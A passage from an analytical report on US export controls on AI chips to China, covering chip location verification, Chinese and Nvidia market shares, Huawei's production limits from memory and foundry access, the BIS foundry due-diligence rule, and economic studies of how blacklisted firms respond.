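If 37 per cent were missing, as the two counts of Megaspeed's chips might suggest, ten requests would have a 99 per cent chance of exposing the problem. If only 1 per cent were missing, ten requests would have a 10 per cent chance, and BIS would need about 300 requests for a 95 per cent chance. This method is much better at catching large diversions than small ones. It also requires a registry of chips and their owners, which BIS doesn't have.

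Location verification would let BIS check chips without visiting or moving them. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with its secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of a round trip corresponds to at most 100 kilometres. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds.

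A slow reply proves much less, because network traffic can delay an honest chip. The verifier therefore has to allow some slack, and a smuggler can try to hide within it by relaying messages to China over a fast private line. Rajaraman and colleagues estimate the greatest distance that a smuggler could hide:

hidden distance = signal speed × (longest time allowed − fastest honest reply) ÷ 2

When a chip's location is checked by signal timing, an error of ten milliseconds could hide 1,000 kilometres of distance. In simulations, the timing of ordinary 5G connections varied by about 39 milliseconds, enough to hide more than the distance between Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen. A low-latency form of 5G reduced this to 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 kilometres. That would be precise enough to tell whether a chip was in Malaysia or China, but less reliable for Hanoi, which is under 200 kilometres from the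 Chinese border. The system would also need a 5G radio inside each chip's package, so it could not help with chips already sold.

A simpler version would use the internet and existing chips. Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have made a basic prototype for the H100 and that Nvidia is working on its own version, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. They put the cost at under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the trusted servers. At recent Shenzhen prices, the annual cost would equal the price of one to four B300 servers.

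Mills, citing Bloomberg, reports that Nvidia now requires companies seeking partner status, particularly in Southeast Asia, to enrol in a software system that can track chips' locations, though enrolment doesn't automatically require them to share those locations with Nvidia or the US government. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that a data-centre operator can disable or remove such software. Timing checks are harder to fake but work only when a chip is running and connected. They could not have shown whether Megaspeed's missing chips were in a warehouse or on a plane, but a chip that fails to respond for months would give BIS a reason to send an inspector.

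The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would make the Commerce Department require location verification on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, the latest step that Avellar and Grunewald recorded in September. The bill still needs to pass the full House and the Senate to become law.

Location checks would not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. To address this, Avellar and Grunewald propose using cloud companies' billing records and usage logs to audit how much computing power each company provides to each customer. Cloud companies would probably have to share this information with one another to catch customers that split their rentals among several providers.

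## Production and sales data: is China replacing American chips?

Chinese companies now make about half of the AI chips sold openly in China, up from 41 per cent in 2025. But Huawei, by far the largest of them, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power in 2026 as Nvidia. The Chinese share can grow while total supply stays small, because export controls and Beijing's policy have kept most of Nvidia's output out of the Chinese market. Until 2026, much of the production counted as Chinese depended on processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

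### Shares of the Chinese market

Chinese companies shipped about 1.65 million of the roughly 4 million AI accelerator cards supplied in China in 2025, or 41 per cent, while Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million (The Decoder, *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*). The 41 per cent figure comes from a report by the market research firm IDC, which Reuters reviewed (Khaleej Times, *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*, April 2026). Huawei shipped 812,000 of the Chinese cards, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head 265,000, and Baidu's Kunlunxin and the chip designer Cambricon 116,000 each.

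Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell to 34 per cent in the first half of 2026 and Huawei's rose to 28 per cent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), from the investor site AdValorem, which credits IDC through Reuters, puts the whole market at 2.008 million units. Just over a million of these were chips designed only for AI, as opposed to graphics processors. Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon made 95 per cent of the AI-only chips, so these four companies had about 48 per cent of the whole market. Other Chinese firms make graphics processors, so the Chinese share had plausibly passed 50 per cent, as *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported in July.

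AdValorem also gives growth rates, which can be combined with the totals for 2025 to estimate shipments in each half-year.

| Period | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1,210,000 | 310,000 |
| Second half of 2025 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| First half of 2026 | 678,000 | 572,000 |

The estimates for 2025 are rough because IDC may have changed its definitions between the two reports. If they are about right, Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped about 260,000 more, making up about half of the drop. Makers of AI-only chips together shipped about 450,000 more, making up most of it.

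IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia chips is puzzling because Nvidia's annual filing describes the company as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market, according to Tom's Hardware. AdValorem reports that IDC's data contain no B200s or B300s, so smuggled Blackwell chips probably don't explain the number. IDC may be counting weaker cards that Nvidia could still sell, or stock that distributors already held. In either case, unit counts are a poor measure of how much computing power China received.

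The figures for 2025 show how misleading units can be. McGuire notes that the H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic, has more than six times the processing power of the H20. He also cites DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's best chip that year, the Ascend 910C, performed about 60 per cent as well as an H100. If all of Nvidia's cards had been H20s and all of Huawei's had been 910Cs, the totals would have been:

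Nvidia: 2,200,000 ÷ 6 ≈ 370,000 H100e

Huawei: 812,000 × 0.6 ≈ 490,000 H100e

Huawei would have supplied more computing power with 20 per cent of the cards than Nvidia did with 55 per cent. The real mix of chips was more varied, and the H20's fast memory makes it better at inference than this comparison suggests. Still, Huawei may have overtaken Nvidia's lawful sales in computing power well before it came close in number of cards. Huawei's total also roughly matches Epoch AI's central estimate of the computing power smuggled into China that year.

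### How far Huawei trails Nvidia

Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, can do about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, roughly half as many as an H100. Epoch AI compares it with Nvidia's B300 using 4-bit arithmetic, which companies increasingly use for inference:

13,500 trillion ÷ 2,000 trillion = 6.75

The gap is smaller for memory bandwidth. The 950DT, the better version of the Ascend 950, can move 4 terabytes a second, against 8 for the B300. If it costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two move the same amount of data per dollar. That matters for inference because a chip has to reread the model's weights for each word it generates.

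Training is harder for Huawei because its software is much less mature than Nvidia's. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, but only to run its models. By Epoch AI's estimate, that order would take half of the 950DTs Huawei will make in 2026.

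Huawei also tries to compensate for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack, and it is due to ship a system of 8,192 chips in late 2026. Every chip in an Nvidia rack can communicate with every other at full speed, but Huawei can't provide that across thousands of chips. Data travelling between distant parts of its system share links that can become congested, so performance depends on how well the software keeps related work close together. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well it does so.

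For total output, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million in 2026:

Huawei: 1.5 million chips ≈ 880,000 H100e

Nvidia: 5.9 million chips ≈ 23 million H100e

Huawei's output is a quarter of Nvidia's in units but less than 4 per cent in computing power. The computing power figure rises to at most 6 per cent using the ends of Epoch AI's ranges that most favour Huawei. Including other Chinese makers would raise the national total. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, up 136 per cent, but will hold about 13 per cent of the world market.

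In November 2026 Epoch AI published an analysis of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. The site has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2.

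Epoch AI based the Horinger estimate partly on satellite images, checking whether cooling fans were turning and how much heat the cooling equipment could remove. The site grew from 19,000 H100e in June 2025 to 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August. It draws about 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. An H100 server uses about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so Huawei's equipment needs roughly two-thirds more electricity for the same amount of computation.

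Seven per cent of Colossus 2 is still a lot of computing power. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, which may be generous for Ascend chips, Horinger could perform 10^25 operations in about four days. China could therefore use domestic hardware to train models like those at the frontier a few years ago, if the software worked well enough. But companies competing with the leading American laboratories are trying to match training runs that keep growing.

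### Equipment and yields

SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, has to print fine circuits without extreme ultraviolet lithography. Its best mass-production process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next generation of chips, Rubin. SMIC can print somewhat finer circuits by splitting each pattern into several exposures, but every extra step takes machine time and risks ruining the wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory prints many chips.

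Yield is the share of dies cut from a wafer that work. If defects fall at random, with an average of *D* per square centimetre, a die of area *A* escapes them with probability

yield = e^(−*AD*)

The 910C contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Huawei reduced the die size to about 400 square millimetres in the Ascend 950. If SMIC had 0.25 defects per square centimetre, a hypothetical figure, 19 per cent of the larger dies would work, compared with 37 per cent of the smaller ones. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so a 300-millimetre wafer would produce about 65 working dies instead of 20.

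This probably explains why the 950 has less processing power than the 910C it succeeds, which McGuire noticed in Huawei's published plans. He took it as a sign that Chinese factories were struggling to make powerful chips in quantity. Epoch AI's explanation is similar but less bleak for Huawei, since a company can make many more chips if it accepts weaker ones.

SMIC's capacity seems to have become less of a problem. In the SemiAnalysis article *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is also building its own factories, and its spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024.

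Much of this equipment came from abroad. After Washington announces new limits, Japan and the Netherlands often take six months to match them, if at all, and Chinese companies use the time to order years' worth of machines. China can also still buy some ASML machines that can make 7-nanometre chips. Growth in SMIC's output is therefore only partial evidence that China has learned to do without foreign tools.

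### Memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has become the main limit on Huawei's output. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) was only beginning to make it at scale in 2026.

Until then, Huawei relied on a stockpile of HBM. Washington announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until the end of the month. Patel and colleagues found that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks in that interval, of the 11.4 million it sent in total. A 910C uses eight stacks, so those 7 million were enough for 875,000 chips, more than Huawei made in 2025. Counting other suppliers, China had about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million chips.

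Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall sharply in 2026 as the stockpile ran out. They calculated that CXMT would make only about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. Epoch AI's estimate of Chinese memory supply is similar, but its estimate of Huawei's total output is five times as high:

| Ascend chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
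| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Huawei avoided the shortage largely by designing the 950PR to work without HBM. The chip handles the first stage of inference, in which a model processes the user's request. That stage needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little movement of data, so slow memory reduces performance less. By giving each chip a narrower task, Huawei could use slower memory, which Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for leading models.

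Only 16 per cent of the chips in the table use Chinese HBM, and about a third use foreign HBM. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI estimates, it would produce about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Two factors explain the gap in each year:

2026: 73 times as much usable memory × 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte ≈ 200

2028: 11 times as much usable memory × 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte ≈ 100

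The shortage of memory should ease as CXMT expands, but Nvidia's chips will also improve faster than Huawei's. The American government could slow CXMT by putting it on the Entity List, but in June 2026 it held off as it tried to contain tensions with Beijing, according to *US delays DeepSeek blacklist, exposing AI export-control dilemma* (Li, 2026).

### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

Since 2020, American rules have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei. TSMC nevertheless made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that ended up with Huawei, according to Patel and colleagues. A front company placed the orders. TSMC could see the circuits it was printing, but it relied on the customer to say what the finished product would do and who would receive it.

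Huawei could use each die alone in a 910B or pair two in a 910C. Patel and colleagues estimate that it shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If all the chips in 2024 had been 910Bs, Huawei would have needed:

2024: 507,000 dies

2025: 653,000 × 2 + 152,000 = 1,458,000 dies

That comes to just under 2 million. The dies from TSMC could therefore have covered Huawei's entire output in both years, with hundreds of thousands left for 910Cs made in 2024 and for losses in packaging. SMIC was also making Ascend dies, so Huawei did not depend on TSMC for every chip, but McGuire thinks the vast majority of the 910Bs and 910Cs, or even all of them, may have contained TSMC dies. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC dies in a 910C, along with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

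IDC classifies chips by the company that sells them, so it counts a Huawei card as Chinese wherever its parts came from. Excluding Huawei's 812,000 cards, Chinese companies had about 21 per cent of the market in 2025. Chinese factories probably supplied between 21 and 41 per cent of the market, or less if other Chinese designers also used foreign factories.

The growth in 2025 is poor evidence that restrictions had created a self-sufficient industry, because Huawei was partly using up a stock of diverted components. The 2026 figures are a better test because Huawei depends much more on SMIC for the Ascend 950. They still show substantial growth, though the 430,000 910Cs in Epoch AI's estimate probably use components from the old stock.

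### The due-diligence rule for foundries

BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule for foundries, the factories that make chips designed by other companies. Since October 2023 it had told foundries to be suspicious of any product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS acknowledged that this guidance was not enough. Some chips with fewer transistors exceeded the legal performance limit. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a more powerful product. Foundries often couldn't check, because contracts could forbid them from analysing a customer's design.

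Under the new rule, BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip, whatever the customer calls it. ArentFox Schiff, a law firm, explains why this matters: a foundry that cannot rebut the presumption needs a licence to ship the chip anywhere in the world. There are three main ways to rebut it:

- BIS has approved the designer. Its first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm.
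- An approved packaging company confirms how many transistors the finished product contains.
- The designer is "authorized", which means that it has its headquarters in Taiwan or certain friendly countries, has no parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and gives the foundry information to pass on to BIS every quarter.

The advantage of this design is that neither foundries nor packaging companies have to rely on the customer's word about performance. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and a packaging company can find out how many transistors are in the package. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) reports that BIS also added 16 companies to the Entity List, 14 in China and two in Singapore.

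The authorised status is the weakest part, because a new company in a friendly country can qualify before BIS has vetted it. Such designers originally had until April 2026 to apply for full approval, and would have lost their status 180 days after applying. A Federal Register notice (2026) postponed that deadline to the end of the year. Patel and colleagues also believed in September 2025 that Huawei was still getting network switches and ordinary data-centre processors from TSMC through shell companies.

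BIS tightened the requirements again in November 2026, so foundries can no longer judge a chip's performance from the customer's specifications. TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers, including those that make chips for phones, televisions and cars (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*).

Patel and colleagues pointed out that SMIC can devote more of its capacity to AI chips as long as companies such as Xiaomi and Oppo get their phone processors from TSMC. If a long pause forces those companies to move to SMIC, they will compete with Huawei for wafers, but they will also give SMIC more revenue and practice. The pause could therefore reduce Chinese AI chip output at first and increase it later, although memory would limit output in the meantime.

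### What happened when Washington allowed sales again

The US government has twice reopened the Chinese market to an American chip, and each decision is close to a natural experiment. If Chinese companies buy Chinese chips because of American restrictions, those purchases should slow when the restrictions ease.

The United States restricted the H20 in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow sales again. Nvidia reported no H20 sales to customers in China in the quarter that ended that month. Beijing then discouraged companies from buying the chip. On the estimates above, Huawei's shipments rose by about 60 per cent from the first half of 2025 to the second, even as American policy was becoming more permissive, and by about another 13 per cent in the first half of 2026.

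In January 2026 BIS began reviewing, case by case, applications to sell China the much more powerful H200. The agency expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year, according to the rule in the Federal Register (2026). Sellers had to certify that the exports would not delay any American order, and their customers had to screen remote users.

Few H200s seem to have shipped. According to Tom's Hardware, American regulators required Chinese customers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad, so a company could not comply with both.

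Beijing has also used subsidies and procurement to create demand for Chinese chips. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports in its comment *Domestic substitution in AI chips* that the government subsidises electricity for data centres that use them. This offsets the cost of their higher power use, which at Horinger is about two-thirds more than H100 servers would need. Khaleej Times reports that Beijing has been pushing government agencies and companies to adopt domestic chips. Analysts at Bernstein, cited by Tom's Hardware, noted pressure for domestic suppliers to cover up to 80 per cent of demand.

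Chinese companies would apparently buy more American chips if they could. Epoch AI finds that Chinese AI laboratories still use Nvidia hardware when they can get it, and buyers of smuggled B300 servers have been offering several times the American price. Beijing has therefore partly imposed the switch to Huawei on Chinese companies.

These episodes are good evidence that American restrictions are not the only thing driving substitution, because Beijing kept it going after Washington had relaxed them. They are weaker evidence that the restrictions never mattered. Beijing's campaign against the H20 followed a ban that had shown how quickly the supply could stop, and a three-month reversal does not restore a buyer's confidence. Nvidia's best chips also remained banned throughout. The episodes test whether substitution stops when Washington partly reopens a market it has already disrupted, and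 so far it has not.

According to McGuire, Beijing refused the H20 to get better chips. That explanation was reasonable in December 2025, but Beijing has still not let in the H200, a much better chip, at scale. It may be holding out for Blackwell. But Chinese negotiators also asked Washington in 2025 to relax the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Patel and colleagues. Beijing seems to care about building an industry, even if it is also bargaining, because it turned down finished chips but asked for the memory to make its own.

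### Acceleration or a persistent deficit

The sales figures fit CSIS's argument that the controls turned reluctant Chinese companies into customers for domestic chips. Huawei's shipments nearly doubled in a year, and developers have begun to adapt their models to its hardware. Epoch AI thinks feedback from these users could speed up improvements in Huawei's software, though it says the process is at an early stage.

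McGuire, at the Council on Foreign Relations, focuses mainly on the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. He expected Huawei to produce at most about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. He also calculated that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power in one year than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI estimates that they would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output.

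MERICS takes a position between the two. Its analyst Wendy Chang describes Beijing's policy as "a giant bet" that Chinese chips can compete and that AI development will not suffer while they catch up. MERICS also notes that projected output is a fraction of domestic demand and that all Chinese AI chip companies depend on SMIC.

Forecasters who expected a deficit have been right about the ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's, but they have repeatedly underestimated how many chips Huawei would make. The US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 for 2025 was about a quarter of what IDC, SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI later estimated. McGuire's central assumption was 400,000, and he included 800,000 only as an aggressive scenario. SemiAnalysis expected output to fall in 2026, but it probably almost doubled. Stockpiles of foreign parts and Huawei's willingness to redesign its chips around whatever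 parts it could get both explain part of these errors. Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 could also be too low because of such redesigns, but Huawei's output would have to be ten times the forecast to reach a tenth of Nvidia's.

Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, credits the American bans with allowing China's chip industry to grow (Udinmwen, 2026, *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence*). In the autumn he said that Ascend chips had overtaken Nvidia's in Chinese sales, though he conceded that such data are hard to collect (ServerNews, 2026, *Глава Huawei*). IDC's figures showed Nvidia still ahead in units for the first half of the year. Xu's claim could be true of later months, or of sales measured by revenue or computing power.

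He also has reasons to describe the industry as thriving. Customers are more likely to invest in Huawei's software if they think it has won, and American officials are more likely to drop controls that they think have failed. Huawei's own revenue forecast is more modest. The company expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Divided by Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips, that is $8,000 each, well below the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the 950DT. Either the simpler chips are cheap or Huawei expected to sell fewer than 1.5 million chips.

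### The missing counterfactual

Measuring how much substitution the controls have caused would require knowing how many chips China would have made without them. No such figure exists, and any estimate would depend on which controls one assumes were never imposed.

Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all the advanced dies that Chinese factories could produce. At 60 per cent of an H100 each, that would be about 3 million H100e, over three times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's actual output. This suggests that the controls as a whole have probably held down Chinese production, at least for now.

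The restrictions on finished chips did not necessarily hold down Huawei's output. The relevant comparison for the indigenisation argument is a world in which Washington restricted equipment and memory but let Nvidia sell its best chips freely. Huawei would have had fewer customers and perhaps less money for factories. But it would have had roughly the same amount of memory, so its output in 2026 might not have been much lower. Unrestricted Nvidia sales could have had a larger effect on Huawei's software and on factories that open in 2028.

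The production figures are even less useful for judging the effect of licthe requirements for third countries. Nearly all of them cover shipments before November 2026, when BIS extended its requirements to Malaysia and the other four countries. CXMT already planned to raise its HBM capacity from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, so Chinese output should rise after the new rule even if the rule has no effect. To attribute growth to the rule, analysts would have to find that Chinese companies ordered more domestic chips because they had lost access to smuggled or rented ones, and that Huawei could obtain the memory to fill those orders.

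## Studies of firms and of earlier embargoes

Economists estimate the effects of export controls by comparing companies that the controls hit with similar ones that they missed. Most of these studies find that Chinese companies respond by doing more research or finding domestic suppliers. Companies that the US government blacklists by name also shrink. Earlier embargoes suggest how both can be true. Countries cut off from a technology have usually built a substitute, but it often arrived late, performed worse or contained foreign parts.

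None of the studies tests a licence requirement for third countries. They examine controls on China itself, so they provide evidence about domestic substitutes but almost none about diversion.

### Chinese importers after 2007

The cleanest comparison comes from an older rule. In June 2007 BIS restricted sales to China of certain goods with both civilian and military uses, if the seller knew or should have known that they were for military use. A draft had covered 77 product categories, but BIS dropped 18 of them after public comments. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese companies that had imported any of the 59 controlled products with companies that had imported only the dropped ones. Their data run from 2000 to 2013, and the method is called difference-in-differences:

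effect = change in affected companies − change in comparison companies

Affected companies imported 89.5 per cent less of the controlled goods from the United States and 55.4 per cent less from all countries combined, so other foreign suppliers replaced only part of the lost imports. The companies' spending on research and development rose by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent, and their patenting was still higher six years later. However, their sales fell by 3.4 per cent.

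The most dramatic figure concerns Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods, whose patent applications related to those goods rose by 361 per cent. But they started from almost nothing. The increase was 0.07 applications per supplier a year:

1,321 suppliers × 0.07 ≈ 92 more applications a year

Liu and colleagues also had to identify the suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, the earliest available. A supplier that had developed a substitute was more likely to be selling it in 2014 than one that had tried and failed, so this method may exaggerate the response.

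The results for importers are more robust and hold after controlling for state ownership and tariffs. Applications that were later approved also rose, so the companies were not just filing more worthless ones. But the increase in research spending is no longer statistically significant when each affected company is matched with a very similar one. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research led to lasting improvements in technology or productivity. That is the main question for AI chips, which are also much harder to make than most of the goods covered by the 2007 rule.

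### Companies on the Entity List

Studies disagree about how the Entity List affects innovation. In *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) of the World Bank matched blacklisted Chinese companies with others in the same sector that had similar patent histories. They identified 182 blacklisted companies, and their main estimate covers those added between 2013 and 2019. Patent applications fell by 9.9 per cent after a company was added to the list, or by 14 per cent after adjusting for quality.

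Other studies find the opposite. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found that blacklisting increased patent applications and research spending at companies traded on mainland Chinese stock exchanges between 2017 and 2022. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* (2025), a study of 2,891 publicly traded manufacturers from 2015 to 2023, found that blacklisted companies filed more patents but that their quality fell.

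Differences between the samples probably explain part of the conflict. The World Bank study includes private companies, which may find it harder to raise money for research than publicly traded ones. The later studies also include many companies that the United States blacklisted after 2019, when the Chinese government was pushing self-reliance harder.

The decline that the World Bank study found came entirely from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Blacklisting therefore seems to have hurt innovation mainly by ending collaboration between people. A ban on finished chips would disrupt that collaboration less. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found a related effect on American companies, whose patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 per cent in restricted fields compared with unrestricted ones.

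The studies agree more about upstream companies. Han, Jiang and Mei (2026), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, used patent citations to trace which technologies draw on which others, with data from 2000 to 2021. Sanctioned companies and those that built on their technology became less profitable and less innovative, but companies in the fields that supplied them with ideas became more productive and did more original research. Cao and colleagues also found a modest increase in patents upstream. The equivalent in the chip industry would be Chinese makers of lithography tools and memory, whose products Huawei and SMIC now need. Those products are also the bottlenecks in China's chip supply, so even a modest effect could matter.

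Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) of MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, studied 149 blacklisted Chinese companies in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*. They found that between 2012 and 2024, blacklisting reduced revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and assets by 36 per cent, relative to similar companies. It had no significant effect on solvency, and they conclude that blacklisting makes companies smaller but does not usually put them out of business.

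That conclusion about survival is weaker than it looks because the sample included only blacklisted companies with at least three years of financial data after joining the list, which excludes any company that closed quickly. The fall in revenue may also be overstated, because Albertson and colleagues could not see whether companies had moved business into new affiliates that were not on the list. The Megaspeed case suggests that creating a new company is not difficult.

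### Who replaced the American suppliers

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) followed blacklisted Chinese companies and their former American suppliers for three years. The Chinese companies ended relationships with American suppliers and formed new ones with Chinese suppliers, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Revenue rose at non-American companies that already supplied the blacklisted companies. The study provides direct evidence of domestic sourcing, but it counts relationships and does not measure whether the new suppliers' products were as good.

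The American suppliers did not find replacement customers at home or in allied countries. Compared with exporters of similar size in the same industry, their revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and their employment by 6.6 per cent. Their share prices fell by 2.5 per cent in the 20 days after the announcement, an average loss of $857 million in market value per supplier and about $130 billion in total. Capital spending did not fall significantly, which is some evidence against the argument that lost Chinese sales will make American companies invest less.

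The suppliers also stopped selling to many Chinese companies that were not on any list, which supports the warning BIS received in 2022 about companies that "over-comply" with its rules. This may be the study's most useful finding for Malaysia and the other four countries, because an honest buyer there could lose its supplier even if BIS would have granted a licence.

Analysts draw different policy conclusions from the gains to non-American suppliers. Marco Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the study, emphasises the damage to American companies. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to him, accepts that these companies lose sales because of the controls but argues that the important question is whether foreign competitors take those sales. On this view, Washington should block the other suppliers too.

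In *Throwing sand in the chips*, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre compared exports of restricted products to China with exports of unaffected products and exports to other destinations, from January 2017 to August 2024. American chip exports to China fell by about 21 per cent, while other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66 per cent, or about $11 billion a year. The European Union's equipment exports to China rose by 139 per cent and Japan's by 65 per cent.

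Some of that increase was stockpiling before Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls in 2023, and a second statistical method puts the overall rise at only 23 per cent. Even so, China imported more chipmaking equipment after a control that was supposed to limit its chipmaking. Taiwan was the exception, as its exports of both chips and equipment to China fell. Bonnet and colleagues attribute this to Taiwan's close ties with the American industry.

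### What patents and research budgets miss

Most of this research measures innovation by counting patents, which record claims to an invention, not the ability to manufacture it. A chip factory's most valuable knowledge is often the temperatures, timings and chemical mixtures that it keeps secret. If SMIC raised its yield from 20 to 40 per cent, it would double its output of working chips, possibly without filing a patent.

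Chinese patents are especially hard to interpret. China IPR's *Using and Misusing Chinese Patent Data* (2026) notes that patent counts reflect government incentives and commercial strategy as well as invention. CSIS's *Are Patents Indicative of Chinese Innovation?* reports that a national strategy for 2011 to 2020 encouraged incentives for domestic filing, and that many of the resulting patents covered small design changes.

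Boeing, Brandt and colleagues (2025) tried to measure patent quality directly in *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation*. They used a language model to compare the text of patents filed in China from 1985 to 2019 and estimate how much each had influenced the direction of later patents. The average influence of important patents fell steadily. The number of breakthrough patents kept rising, but at a third to a quarter of its earlier growth rate. A 40 per cent increase in a company's patent applications could therefore represent a much smaller increase in useful invention.

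Higher research spending does not necessarily produce better technology. A company can spend a billion dollars recreating a machine it used to buy and end up with a worse one. Han and colleagues call this "reinventing the wheel". In sectors where Chinese and American technology had diverged, Chinese companies filed more patents but were less productive and less profitable. SCCEI's *How Does "Decoupling" Affect Firm Performance and Innovation*, a summary of an earlier draft, reports that the extra patents came first and the productivity losses followed after two to three years.

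### Subsidies that arrive with the controls

Suppose that research spending rises by 50 per cent in companies affected by an export control and by 10 per cent in similar companies that are unaffected (invented figures). The difference-in-differences estimate is 40 percentage points. If the government also gave the affected companies subsidies that raised their spending by 25 points, the loss of American goods accounts for the other 15.

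The 25 points should be subtracted only if Beijing had already planned the subsidies, because subsidies created in response to the control are part of its effect. China's main chip investment fund received about $20 billion in its first phase and a further $28 billion in a second phase that began in 2019, according to Bonnet and colleagues. The first phase predates the chip controls, but nobody knows how large the second would have been without them. Beijing and Washington also tend to choose the same technologies, because both consider them strategic, so comparing affected products with unaffected ones does not separate the effect of the control from that of subsidies Beijing had already planned.

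Subsidies can also distort the comparison group. Albertson and colleagues describe research on Russia after 2014, when Western governments sanctioned selected companies over the annexation of Crimea. One study, by Nigmatulina, found that the sanctioned companies' revenue and capital increased. Other researchers attribute such results to government contracts, loans and subsidies, which left less credit for companies that were not sanctioned. This support helped the sanctioned companies at the expense of those they were compared with, which partly explains why they looked successful.

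Some evidence suggests that subsidies don't fully explain the response in China. In the 2007 study, private companies accounted for most of the response, although they can receive subsidies too. Han and colleagues found that an earlier Chinese programme for strategic industries improved companies' cash flow but not the quality of their innovation. Subsidies alone evidently did not produce much invention while companies could still buy the foreign product.

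### Five earlier embargoes

Historical cases show something that patents can't, which is whether the target ended up with a working product.

| Buyer and goods denied | Substitute | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
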